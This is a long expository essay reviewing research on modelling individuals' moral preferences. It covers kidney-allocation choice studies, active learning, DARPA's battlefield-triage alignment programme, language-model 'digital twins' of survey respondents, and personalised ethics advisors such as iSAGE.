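Two answers are far too few to estimate her weights. They fit any weights that make a dependant worth between five and ten years, and scaling up such weights always makes the answers look more probable. The estimates become stable only when she answers many cases, including some near-ties on which she wavers, or when the software penalises large weights.

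The formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its basic form, each option has a positive score p, and the probability of choosing A is pA/(pA + pB). If p is exp(w·x), dividing the top and bottom by pA gives the formula above.

### Who should get the kidney?

Duke University philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and various colleagues have applied this method to kidney allocation. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people online to choose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients. The patients differed in such things as how much they drank and whether they also had skin cancer.

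That study combined everyone's answers into a single set of scores. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), which reuses the data, points out that the participants' preferences varied greatly. Pooled scores might suit a hospital that needs one policy, but Flora's advisor needs scores based on her own answers.

Other studies by the group measure individuals' priorities. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) had participants choose between pairs of patients in which one always had the longer life expectancy and the other always had more dependants. How often a participant chose the patient with the longer life expectancy showed directly which factor she cared about more.

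Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected far more answers from each person. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first of two studies, each patient had four features: decades of life gained, child dependants, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, expected weekly working hours after the transplant, and obesity. Nineteen people in the first study and 52 in the second gave at least 300 answers.

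In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) used these data to test how well a model fitted to some of a person's answers predicts the rest. For each of 15 participants from the first study and 40 from the second, they fitted a model to 70 per cent of the answers and used it to predict the other 30 per cent, repeating this 20 times. The weighted-sum model was right 90 per cent of the time in the first study and 89 per cent in the second. By comparison, a trait score that correlates at 0.30 with an outcome correctly places only 60 per cent of people in the upper or lower half on that outcome.

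Part of this success must come from easy pairs. Boerstler and colleagues drew most pairs at random, so many will have had an obvious answer. They also repeated six pairs in every session, and on three of these more than 99 per cent of answers agreed. If those repeats stayed in the later analysis, the same pair would often have appeared in both the answers used for fitting and those held back for testing.

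A personal model's accuracy should also be compared with that of another person's model. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted-sum model to each participant and checked how often each pair of participants' models picked the same patient. On average, the models agreed 80 per cent of the time in the first study and 78 per cent in the second. A stranger's weights would therefore reproduce roughly four-fifths of Flora's choices, if her model describes her well, and her own weights would perhaps halve the errors. This comparison is rough, because one figure measures agreement between models and the other measures success in predicting real answers. Agreement ranged from 52 per cent for the least similar pair to 97 per cent for the most similar, so a personal model is most useful to people whose priorities are unusual.

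Participants said who *should* get the kidney, so their answers are moral judgements rather than ratings of comfort or predictions of behaviour. But they judged quickly, with half of the answers to the repeated pairs taking about six seconds or less. They also did not always answer the same pair the same way, which limits how accurate any model can be.

The weights are also useless for other subjects. Before the method could help with Marek's reference, a designer would have to decide which features of references matter, such as how exaggerated the letter is, how close the friend is and who else wants the job. Flora would then have to start again, choosing between pairs of letters.

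### Choosing the next question

Few users would finish 600 questions. In the second kidney study, only 29 of the 82 people recruited finished them all. One remedy is to choose each question based on the answers so far, which computer scientists call active learning. If Flora thinks a dependant is worth between five and ten extra years of life, the software should ask her about seven or eight years rather than waste her time asking about one or forty.

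In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test two ways of choosing which pair of cases to ask about next. One picks the pair that comes closest to a tie under the current estimate of the user's weights. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps a range of plausible models and picks the pair whose answer should narrow that range the most. The researchers compared both methods with asking about random pairs. Each simulated user weighed 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. The researchers then tested the learned weights on 1,000 other pairs.

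Adaptive questions worked better than random ones as long as the simulated user had fixed weights and the software used the right kind of model. The researchers then tested cases that violated these assumptions.

In some simulations, the users changed their priorities partway through, for example from weighing every feature to considering only the one that mattered most to them. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning again within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither adaptive method did better than random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes they did worse. The software had used the early answers to choose pairs that were informative about weights the user no longer had.

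Other simulated users made their choices without adding up weights. Some followed if-then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 whatever their exact age, and some used facts that the software didn't have. The advantage of adaptive questions shrank as users departed further from a weighted sum, and eventually disappeared.

Inconsistent answers did less damage when users wavered only on close calls. In that case, the Bayesian method still did better than choosing questions at random, even when users wavered a lot. But when the users' weights shifted from one question to the next, the method helped only if the shifts were small.

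These results come from artificial users, so they show when adaptive questioning would fail but not how often it does. There is reason to expect problems with real people, because the software learns most from close calls, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers are least stable on those questions. A cautious designer could include some random pairs so that a few early answers don't determine every later question.

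### What a weighted sum leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out how people make such decisions. Participants discussed which features should count, then thought aloud as they chose one patient from each of three pairs.

Participants' accounts of how they decided partly matched the model. Several gave patients points and added up the points. When the interviewers showed them five ways of deciding, many said that assigning weights came closest to what they did. But they could say only which features weighed more, not how much more, which is a good reason to infer the weights from choices.

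Other things they did are hard to fit into a weighted sum:

- Thresholds. Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise changed the numbers before using them. One did not distinguish between one dependant and two, because a child who loses a parent suffers enormously either way. A single weight per dependant makes the step from one to two as large as the step from none to one.
- Interactions. Two participants thought dependants mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. The weight of one feature then depends on the value of another.
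- Rankings. One participant looked at years of life first and turned to dependants only if the years were close. A weighted sum can imitate a strict ranking by making one weight very large, but it has no place for "only if they're close".

Four of the 20 also changed their minds while explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's working hours should not count, then used them as a sign of the quality of life after the transplant.

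Cousins and colleagues designed a model that allows for thresholds and interactions. It learns a curve that converts each feature into points, rather than multiplying the feature by a fixed weight, and the curve for one feature can depend on the value of another. It then adds up the points and compares the patients as before. For one participant, the curves showed that whether a patient had dependants mattered much more than how many, and that extra decades of life counted only when the patient had no dependants. The participant's past choices reflected these rules, but a single list of weights could not express them.

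The new model hardly improved the predictions, however. The table gives the average share of held-back answers that each kind of model predicted correctly.

| Model, fitted separately to each person | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% |
| Curves with interactions | 90% | 90% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 86% | 85% |
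| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% |

Even for the participant with the threshold for dependants, accuracy rose only from 76 to 78 per cent, which is less than the typical variation between splits of the data. A straight line approximates a step tolerably well when patients have zero, one or two dependants, but it would be less accurate for a patient with six.

The weighted sum is good enough if the aim is only to predict more choices of the same kind. If Flora is to check the profile, the curves are better, because she can look at one and say whether additional children after the first really make no difference to her. Cousins and colleagues recommend faithful models for moral decisions partly for this reason, since no outside standard could show whether the predictions are right.

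Even an accurate curve doesn't show why a person counts a factor. Keswani and colleagues found that some interviewees held a patient's drinking against him because it suggested he would not look after the kidney. Others did so because he had been warned and had brought the illness on himself. The two groups could make the same choices about patients who still drink, and so get the same weight for drinking. They might disagree about a patient who has been sober for ten years, but a model given only how much he used to drink would predict the same answer for both. Exosoul tried to record this kind of difference with its ratings of reasons, and the kidney studies have no equivalent.

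Forcing a choice also hides indecision. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) describe most earlier work as concerned with strict preferences. In *Indecision Modeling*, they set out to model indecision as well, using a study of who should get a kidney in which patients differed in age, drinking and young dependants. A hospital has to give the kidney to someone, but an advisor doesn't have to choose. If its model gives Flora a 0.55 probability of choosing one option over the other, it could tell her that her priorities are almost evenly balanced.

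### Four attributes for battlefield triage

In the Moment is a military medicine research programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It concerns triage, the decision about whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. According to Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the aim is to build software that decides as a trusted human would, and to score how closely the software matches the human. Trust here means a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the software.

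The programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree even when they are equally competent. It assumes that stable differences between them, called decision-making attributes, explain some of the disagreement. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of presentation slides, list four:

- Merit focus is how far someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened. A medic with a high score might treat an injured bystander before the driver who caused the crash.
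- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety is how far someone puts his own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far someone would go and look for more casualties instead of treating the ones already found.

Merit and affiliation are clearly moral questions, but whether to search or stay may be a matter of professional judgement, and a medic's score for personal safety could reflect fear as easily as principle. The four attributes describe how people set priorities, whether or not they approve of setting them that way.

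To assess a participant, the researchers present triage cases, which they call probes, and record the participant's decisions. These are scenario questions, but they produce scores for general tendencies, as a trait scale does. The slides do not explain how decisions become scores. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier dataset from the programme. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios in which some options express a high level of an attribute and others a low one. Each scenario's writer labelled the options, and at least one other researcher checked them.

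That dataset covers six attributes: protocol focus (sticking to the rules), fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Moral desert closely resembles merit focus, and continuing care resembles the "stay" half of search or stay. The scenarios are spread very unevenly across the attributes, with 21 for utilitarianism but only three for protocol focus.

### Setting an AI to match a person

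The AI in these experiments is usually a language model, which receives the scenario as text. Hu and colleagues gave their models added instructions that defined an attribute and described how someone with a high or low level of it behaves. They did not retrain the models.

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they also used a vote. To set the AI to high fairness, they asked for five answers under the high-fairness instructions and five under the low-fairness ones. Each high-fairness answer added 1 to the score of the option it named, and each low-fairness answer subtracted 1. If the high-fairness answers favour A by four to one and the low-fairness answers favour B by four to one, A scores 4 − 1 = 3 and B scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the AI chooses A.

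The best of the four models, Llama 2 13B, picked the option with the right label about half the time without instructions. With instructions, it did so 80 per cent of the time for high targets and 76 per cent for low ones, and adding the vote raised these figures to 83 and 86 per cent. Another model, Falcon 7B, never did much better than chance for both kinds of target.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software for comparing such methods. In its demonstration, an AI must choose whom to treat first after a car injures a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse, and without a target the AI treats him first. When its instructions set a target of high moral desert, it treats the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

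On the same 62 scenarios, instructions alone raised average accuracy from about 50 per cent to between 66 and 75 per cent, depending on the language model. The starting figure is largely due to scoring each scenario with both a high and a low target. A model that ignores the target gives the same answer both times, so in a two-option scenario it is right once and wrong once. Larger models were not clearly better, since one with 7 billion parameters reached 75 per cent and one with 70 billion reached 74.

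These accuracies measure how well the AI can act out a description that a researcher has written. The AI needs this ability to match a person, but the accuracies don't show that the description fits anyone. If Flora thinks fairness means putting the worst-off first, and the scenario's author thinks it means treating everyone identically, an AI set to "high fairness" will use the author's definition.

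Settings of "high" and "low" are also too coarse for most people, who fall between the two. An older technique handles intermediate levels more naturally. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier triage system that stored past decisions with the attribute level each one expressed. For a new case, the system found similar stored decisions for each option, averaged their levels, and picked the option whose average was nearest the target level. If the target was 0.5 and the averages for two options were 0.7 and 0.4, it picked the second.

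Mainali and colleagues compared this technique with the language-model method on choices between health insurance plans, using three invented people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. The two methods matched these targets about equally well, with the older one slightly better for the person at 0.5. This study didn't involve real people either, and a neural network estimated the risk level of each plan.

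McVay and colleagues report a test with targets taken from human participants, using all four attributes at once. The AI with a target matched them significantly better than the baseline AI without one. According to the slides, the differences held across several language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

### Trust and delegation

The programme's main experiment tested whether people trust an AI more when it decides as they do. The team recruited 75 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii, and reported results for 64. Each participant first made decisions in the assessment cases, and the researchers selected the targets that matched those decisions best and worst. Participants then saw decisions by a matching AI, a mismatched AI and the baseline, and rated how much they trusted each.

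The alignment score compares the participant's decisions in the assessment with the AI's. Its correlation with trust was 0.22 when the AI had a target for one attribute and 0.23 when it had targets for several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but alignment explained only about 5 per cent of the variance in trust. By the formula for medians, alignment would correctly predict whether a trust rating was in the upper or lower half 57 per cent of the time.

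When participants had to choose between the matching AI and the baseline, they chose the matching one 85 per cent of the time. They were also more likely to choose it when its decisions were closer to their own. This result is much more striking than the modest correlation. One possible explanation is that some people distrust all machines and others trust them readily. Such differences make ratings harder to compare across people, but they cancel out when one person compares two machines.

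The slides attribute the figure of 85 per cent to "delegators", which might mean all the participants or only those willing to delegate. The accompanying analysis covers 256 choices, four for each of the 64 participants, which suggests that it means everyone. But participants had to choose one of the two machines and could not turn down both. In the programme, trust means being willing to hand over the decision, and preferring one AI to another is weaker than that.

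Still, the experiment supports the claim that people trust decisions that resemble their own, and its participants were trained medics judging the kind of decisions they might face. The finding is useful for designing an advisory system because people are unlikely to use an advisor they distrust.

The assessment recorded what participants decided when they first met the cases, and the trust ratings recorded how they reacted to similar decisions. Neither shows that the profile matches anyone's considered preferences. Suppose a medic favours patients from his own unit but would conclude on reflection that he ought to go by injuries alone. An AI with the same bias would match his assessment and probably earn his trust. He would also find it harder to notice the bias, because the AI's advice would seem sensible to him. To separate trust from accuracy, the researchers would need to ask participants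 for a considered judgement after discussion and see whether the AI matched that judgement or the earlier decisions.

McVay and colleagues also compared the assessments with behaviour in virtual reality, where participants moved around a simulated emergency. They state that the assessments predicted the order in which participants treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged the casualties, how close they stayed and how they responded to a threat. The slides give no effect sizes, so readers cannot tell how well the scores predict this behaviour. Even a large effect would be evidence of how the medics act rather than of what they think is right.

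All of these findings come from the programme's own slides. McVay, who leads the evaluation team, works for the contractor CACI, and her co-authors include staff of Kitware, which developed the language-model software described above. An independent team has more freedom to publish a failure, although the slides declare no conflicts of interest and contractors routinely report on their own projects.

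The list of attributes is also provisional. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, written for companies that might apply for related funding, states that there is no canonical set. The agency wants applicants to find attributes that predict trust and apply beyond a single field, and it has added cyber defence as a test case alongside triage.

Selecting attributes by how well they predict trust makes sense for DARPA, which wants soldiers to delegate decisions to software, but a moral advisor needs a different criterion. How quickly a medic moves on to the next patient might predict which AI he trusts, even if he doesn't care about it on reflection. A principle that he and nearly all his colleagues hold, such as never abandoning a patient who is still conscious, would predict almost nothing, because it would hardly distinguish one medic from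 another. DARPA's criterion could therefore exclude that principle, although an advisor that ignored it would give him bad advice.

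## Predicting a person's answers with a language model

A language model can take a description of Flora and a question in ordinary words, such as whether it would be wrong to extend Marek's three weeks in charge to a year, and produce the answer someone like her would probably give. Researchers call this a simulation of the person, or her "digital twin". Unlike the kidney method, it does not need a designer to list the relevant features of a case in advance.

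Developers can describe Flora to the model by putting her questionnaire scores in the prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt might state that she is at the 80th percentile for honesty-humility and ask how she would answer a question. A fuller prompt contains all her survey answers or the transcript of a long interview, so the model can also use details that no scale records, such as her years working in a shop. Developers can instead fine-tune the model by continuing its training on things Flora has written, which makes it more likely to produce her wording and perhaps her views.

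There is much better evidence for prompting than for fine-tuning on a person's writings, because researchers have compared prompted models' answers with those of thousands of real people.

### A thousand interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults talk for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer about their lives and views of society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The team first ran its simulations on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and has since repeated them on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer Anthropic model. The results below are from Claude Opus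 5.5 unless stated otherwise.

The simulations had to predict each person's answers to 150 of the survey questions. If a prompt contained someone's survey answers, the researchers removed the one the model had to predict. They also compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 that overlapped, since the model could have copied those answers from the transcript.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
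|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The majority answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short self-portrait that the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts improved on the majority answer by only one percentage point, while an interview improved on it by ten. When the simulation that combined interview and survey answers departed from the answer that demographics suggested, it matched the participant 64 per cent of the time, while the demographic answer was right about a quarter of the time.

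When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. An interview of about 24 minutes would therefore have kept three-quarters of the improvement over the majority answer.

The model succeeds partly by finding answers in the interviews. They contained the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and some basis for inferring it for another 40%. For example, someone who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. Facts are easier to infer this way than moral views, since Flora's job history doesn't show whether she approves of lying for a friend.

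Three of the authors have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Normalised accuracy

People often quote the original result as "85 per cent". *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a conceptual paper about AI copies of individuals, gives about 85 per cent for simulations with interviews and 70 per cent for those with demographics alone, and warns that neither is the share of answers the model got right. They are normalised figures:

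normalised accuracy = share of answers the model predicts correctly / share of answers the person repeats on the retest

With the raw figures for the combined simulation, this is 72.8 / 79.5, or 92 per cent. The reason for dividing is that nobody should expect a model to predict answers that the person herself changes within two weeks. (The ratio can exceed 1, because a person's second answers are themselves an unsteady guide to her first.)

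Dividing by 79.5 per cent raises the scores of simple methods too. Random guessing has a normalised accuracy of 44 per cent, and giving everyone the majority answer has 75 per cent (59.3 / 79.5). A method reported as "92 per cent as accurate as the person" therefore scores 17 points higher than the very crude method of giving everyone the majority answer.

A more informative measure is the share of the gap between the majority answer's accuracy and the person's own consistency that the model closes. The combined simulation closes 67 per cent of this gap, (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), and the simulation based on the interview alone closes half.

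Newer models score higher, but they don't seem to learn much more from each person's data. On the same questions, GPT-4o predicted 65.6 per cent of answers correctly with interviews and 56.2 per cent with demographics, a difference of 9.4 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about four points higher with each, so the difference was still about nine points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better general knowledge of how Americans answer surveys.

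### Moral questions are harder

Park and colleagues report results separately for 30 questions on social and moral attitudes. The last column of the table shows how far the combined simulation moved from the demographic simulation toward the person's own consistency, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Questions | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Person's own retest | Distance covered |
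|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 69% | 79% | 44% |
| Political attitudes and voting | 62% | 71% | 78% | 56% |
| Self-descriptions | 45% | 68% | 76% | 74% |
| Facts and behaviour | 65% | 81% | 85% | 80% |

By these rounded figures, personal data helped least with social and moral attitudes, and correcting for chance matches does not change the order. Participants repeated their moral answers as often as their answers in general, so changeable opinions do not explain this. The published results do not include a majority baseline for the moral questions alone.

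Predictions based on interviews were also less accurate for these questions (65 per cent correct) than predictions based on a person's other survey answers (68 per cent), although interviews did better on facts and behaviour. The researchers suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because this is "predicting like with like". A designer with half an hour of Flora's time should probably ask her moral questions rather than ask about her life story.

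The questions may also need to be closely related to the ones she will ask. In an earlier check on 100 participants, GPT-4o was 64.3 per cent accurate when it had all of a person's survey answers except the one it was predicting. Accuracy fell to 60.2 per cent when the researchers removed the whole block of related questions. Demographics alone gave 56.2 per cent in the full sample, so roughly half of the benefit of the survey answers seems to have come from closely related questions. Answers about euthanasia and taxation might therefore be little help with Marek's reference.

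The simulations also linked people's attitudes too closely to their political ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 in the combined simulation, and 0.57 in the simulation that used demographics alone. Suppose Flora is left-wing on most subjects but opposes abortion. The model would probably get her view of abortion wrong, and she would probably care about that error more than about most others.

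The model's probability estimates are more encouraging for an advisor. For 200 of the participants, the researchers asked the model to state a probability for each possible answer, and these probabilities matched how often the answers turned out to be right. They were also far more informative when the model was given interviews and survey answers than when it was given demographics. An advisor could therefore warn Flora when its prediction is little better than a guess.

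### New questions for 2,000 people

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes another large test, in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The four survey waves took nearly two and a half hours in total. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on building twins from existing survey panels, reports that the twins built from these answers were about 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent after normalisation. These figures imply that people were about 82 per cent consistent with themselves. This first test did not compare the twins with simulations based on demographics alone.

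Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects ranging from fairness and privacy to luxury goods, and 1,784 did. The researchers put each person's earlier answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1 to create a "digital twin", then compared the twin's responses with the person's on 164 outcomes.

Many questions used rating scales, so accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. It is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, with distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If Flora answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans'.

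| Contents of the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The correlation is above zero even with nothing about the person because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to those differences.)

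All those answers did not detectably improve accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They raised the correlation to 0.197, but that explains only 4 per cent of the variance. By the formula for medians, predictions with that correlation would place 56 per cent of people in the correct half, compared with 55 per cent for predictions from demographics.

Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation they got with any setup was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with most of the randomness removed from its answers. A short summary of each person's scores, with percentiles, worked about as well as the full list of answers. This suggests that, for a designer using a similar prompt, a page of Flora's questionnaire results would be nearly as useful as all her individual answers.

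The paper doesn't report moral outcomes as a group. The twins distinguished people better than average on personality, conflict and helping others, but significantly worse when one answer was more socially acceptable than another, and they seemed to favour the acceptable answer. Many moral questions involve conflict or helping others and also have a more socially acceptable answer. A twin might predict that Flora would refuse to exaggerate for Marek only because refusing is more acceptable, whatever her earlier answers suggest.

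Personal data helped much more in Park's project than in Peng's, perhaps partly because the projects used different measures of accuracy and Park's headline results come from a newer model. Peng's twins were closer to the model's generic answers than to the people they represented. Park and colleagues applied some of Peng's tests to their own simulations and found the opposite. Their combined simulation agreed with the participant 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 64 per cent of the time.

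The type of question probably matters too. Park's team predicted some answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng's team predicted responses to new studies, some with material that participants had never seen. Peng's test is closer to how a moral advisory system would be used, because users will mostly ask about situations that no questionnaire covered. A system that reaches 73 per cent on the General Social Survey may therefore not do as well on dilemmas like Marek's.

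### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A model can predict group averages perfectly without distinguishing between two people. Suppose Flora and her brother rate how wrong three acts are, from 1 to 7. She gives them 1, 3 and 5, and he gives them 3, 5 and 7. A model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 for both of them matches the average for each act. Its predictions also correlate perfectly with each person's ratings across the three acts, because both people put the acts in the same order with the same gaps between ratings. But the predictions don't show which of the two takes a stricter view.

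Many impressive results are of this kind. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, cite earlier research in which correlations between models' answers and average human responses were as high as 0.95. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a simulator that needs no interviews or individual training records. On survey questions it had not seen, matching the real distribution would have required moving only 4.5 per cent of the predicted answers to other options, compared with 5.6 per cent if the national figure had been used instead. The simulator could be very useful to a pollster, but it has no information about Flora.

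Correlation can also improve with little or no gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation gives both a 3, which is wrong by one point each time. Twins with full personal data might give them 3 and 5, which is also wrong by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order. In the real answers to this question, personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

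The economic games in Park's study show how a low error can mislead. Participants decided, among other things, how much money to share with a stranger and how much to put into a common pot. The combined simulation's predictions were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. A model that the researchers fine-tuned on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, close to the average difference of 0.21 between participants' own earlier and later choices. But it did this by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone. If most people share half their money, always predicting half will be close for most of them but won't identify the few who keep everything.

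Both errors matter for Flora's advisor. If it cannot distinguish her from other people, it will present the majority's moral views as hers. If it ranks her correctly but misjudges how strongly she objects, it might correctly predict that she minds exaggeration more than most people do and still wrongly predict that she would accept it in this letter.

### Why an assigned personality proves little

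Researchers can easily change a language model's moral verdicts by assigning it a personality. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 500 invented identities that combined age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. The models judged 131 real disputes from an online forum, using a 1-to-5 scale to rate whether the poster or the other people involved deserved more blame.

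Politics and personality had the strongest effects. The models' answers put the least blame on the author under a libertarian-left identity and the most under an authoritarian-right identity. They also put more blame on the author under a conscientious identity than under an agreeable one. Liu and colleagues note that these patterns broadly agree with psychological research on people.

This shows that the word "conscientious" shifts the models' answers in a plausible direction, but not that they answer as any particular conscientious person would. The models may have learned from psychology papers, novels and stereotypes that conscientious people judge strictly, and would then apply this to every conscientious identity. Flora could be very conscientious about deadlines but lenient towards friends in trouble. Even an accurate generalisation about a group is wrong about many of its members,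 as the figures for a correlation of 0.30 showed.

The study's human data cannot settle the matter. The researchers chose disputes on which human judges had split evenly, so the human reference for every dispute is the same pooled rating of 3. That rating does not show how conscientious judges differed from careless ones. Testing for a match would require measuring real people's personalities, collecting their verdicts on the disputes, and checking whether a model with their scores predicted those verdicts better than the majority answer did.

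Using real people's names and words does not fix this problem by itself. Garzon-Vico and colleagues built virtual versions of 25 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies from their interviews, press coverage and annual reports. Text-analysis software scored each executive on five moral foundations. When the prompt contained these scores, the virtual executives' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire correlated with them at 0.60 to 0.67 for care, fairness, loyalty and purity, but only 0.18 for authority.

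Like the results for the triage AI, those correlations show only that a model can answer in line with a description it is given. The test did not compare the virtual executives' answers to the questionnaire with the real executives' answers, so it cannot show whether the scores were right. Later in the study, the researchers compared a larger set of virtual executives with human participants in an earlier experiment, but those participants were not the people the virtual executives were modeled on.

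### An adviser trained on the user's own words

If scores leave out too much, a user's own writing might supply some of what is missing. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose an adviser, iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"). Developers would fine-tune a language model on texts that the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and conversations about moral dilemmas. They might also use records of her behaviour, much as shopping sites use clicks to infer tastes. The model could run on the user's own device to protect her privacy.

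Giubilini and Savulescu co-wrote this paper, which criticises their earlier artificial moral advisor. That advisor took its criteria from the user and would not itself track changes in her values, even if she could update the criteria. The new paper argues that people often do not know their values before they choose, and that their choices partly create those values. In one example, an environmentalist wants to reduce her carbon footprint but is also devoted to a family she can reach only by plane. She must decide which commitment matters more to the person she is, and she may not be able to find out by introspection.

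According to Giubilini and colleagues, she could learn something by looking at her own record from the outside. Friends sometimes notice patterns in people's behaviour that they themselves have missed, and iSAGE would find such patterns in years of text. It might show her that she has written about missing her parents every winter since she moved, and that her remarks about flying have become less severe. She could then decide whether she endorses this change. Giubilini and colleagues describe this process as partly self-discovery and partly self-creation, and they accept that it is uncertain whether language models can do it.

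Personal writing has advantages over a questionnaire. It contains reasons as well as verdicts, it concerns real cases, and its dates can show when a person changed their mind. Flora may have written to her sister that she regretted one of the misleading references, and no trait scale would measure that regret.

But the texts also mix different kinds of things that a profile might predict. A diary entry might record a considered judgement, a message to Marek might record what Flora finds comfortable to say to him, and her old references are examples of her past behaviour. Training that makes all of these texts more probable would not separate the three. If she had written ten cheerful exaggerations and one regretful letter, the exaggerations could easily outweigh the letter. Letting her choose the texts would help only if she chose well. She might leave out the references because she no longer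 stands by them, which would improve the profile, or because they embarrass her, which would hide something she still needs to think about.

Another difficulty is that a fine-tuned model could learn to sound like Flora before it learned to judge like her. Advice in her own phrases would feel familiar, so she might accept it more readily, even if the model would have given the same verdict before fine-tuning.

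Existing experiments offer little support for learning a person's morality from text alone. In the study of chief executives, the versions with only public texts showed little consistent agreement with the scores software had extracted from the same texts. However, executives' public statements are a poor substitute for private reflections, and the researchers had software search the files for relevant passages rather than fine-tuning a model on them.

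Park and colleagues got their best result from a fine-tuned model, which predicted 75.2 per cent of the survey answers correctly. But they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions, and its prompt still included the individual's interview and survey answers. The same model reached 69 per cent without fine-tuning, and 62.2 per cent with fine-tuning but only demographics in the prompt. An older statistical method that combines many decision trees, trained on the same kind of data, did almost as well as the best prompt, at 72.6 per cent.

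These results suggest that a system with a fixed list of moral questions and hundreds of users might not need a language model. It could learn from earlier users how answers to some questions predict answers to others. A language model becomes more useful when someone brings a new case, for which there are no earlier answers to train on.

To test iSAGE fairly, researchers would train it on a person's writings up to a certain date, give it new dilemmas, and compare its predictions with the judgements she reached after thinking about them. They should also test how well her judgements are predicted by the majority answer, a model given only her demographics, and a model trained on somebody else's writings. If the model trained on somebody else's writings did equally well, training on her own would have added nothing.

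### Predicting for patients who cannot answer

Medicine has a related problem with higher stakes when a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, and has left no instructions about treatment. The bioethicists Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use what similar people say they would want to estimate which treatment the patient would want. In 2024, Earp and others proposed a personalised version, P4, which would use a language model adapted to the individual patient. Giubilini and colleagues cite P4 as a relative of iSAGE.

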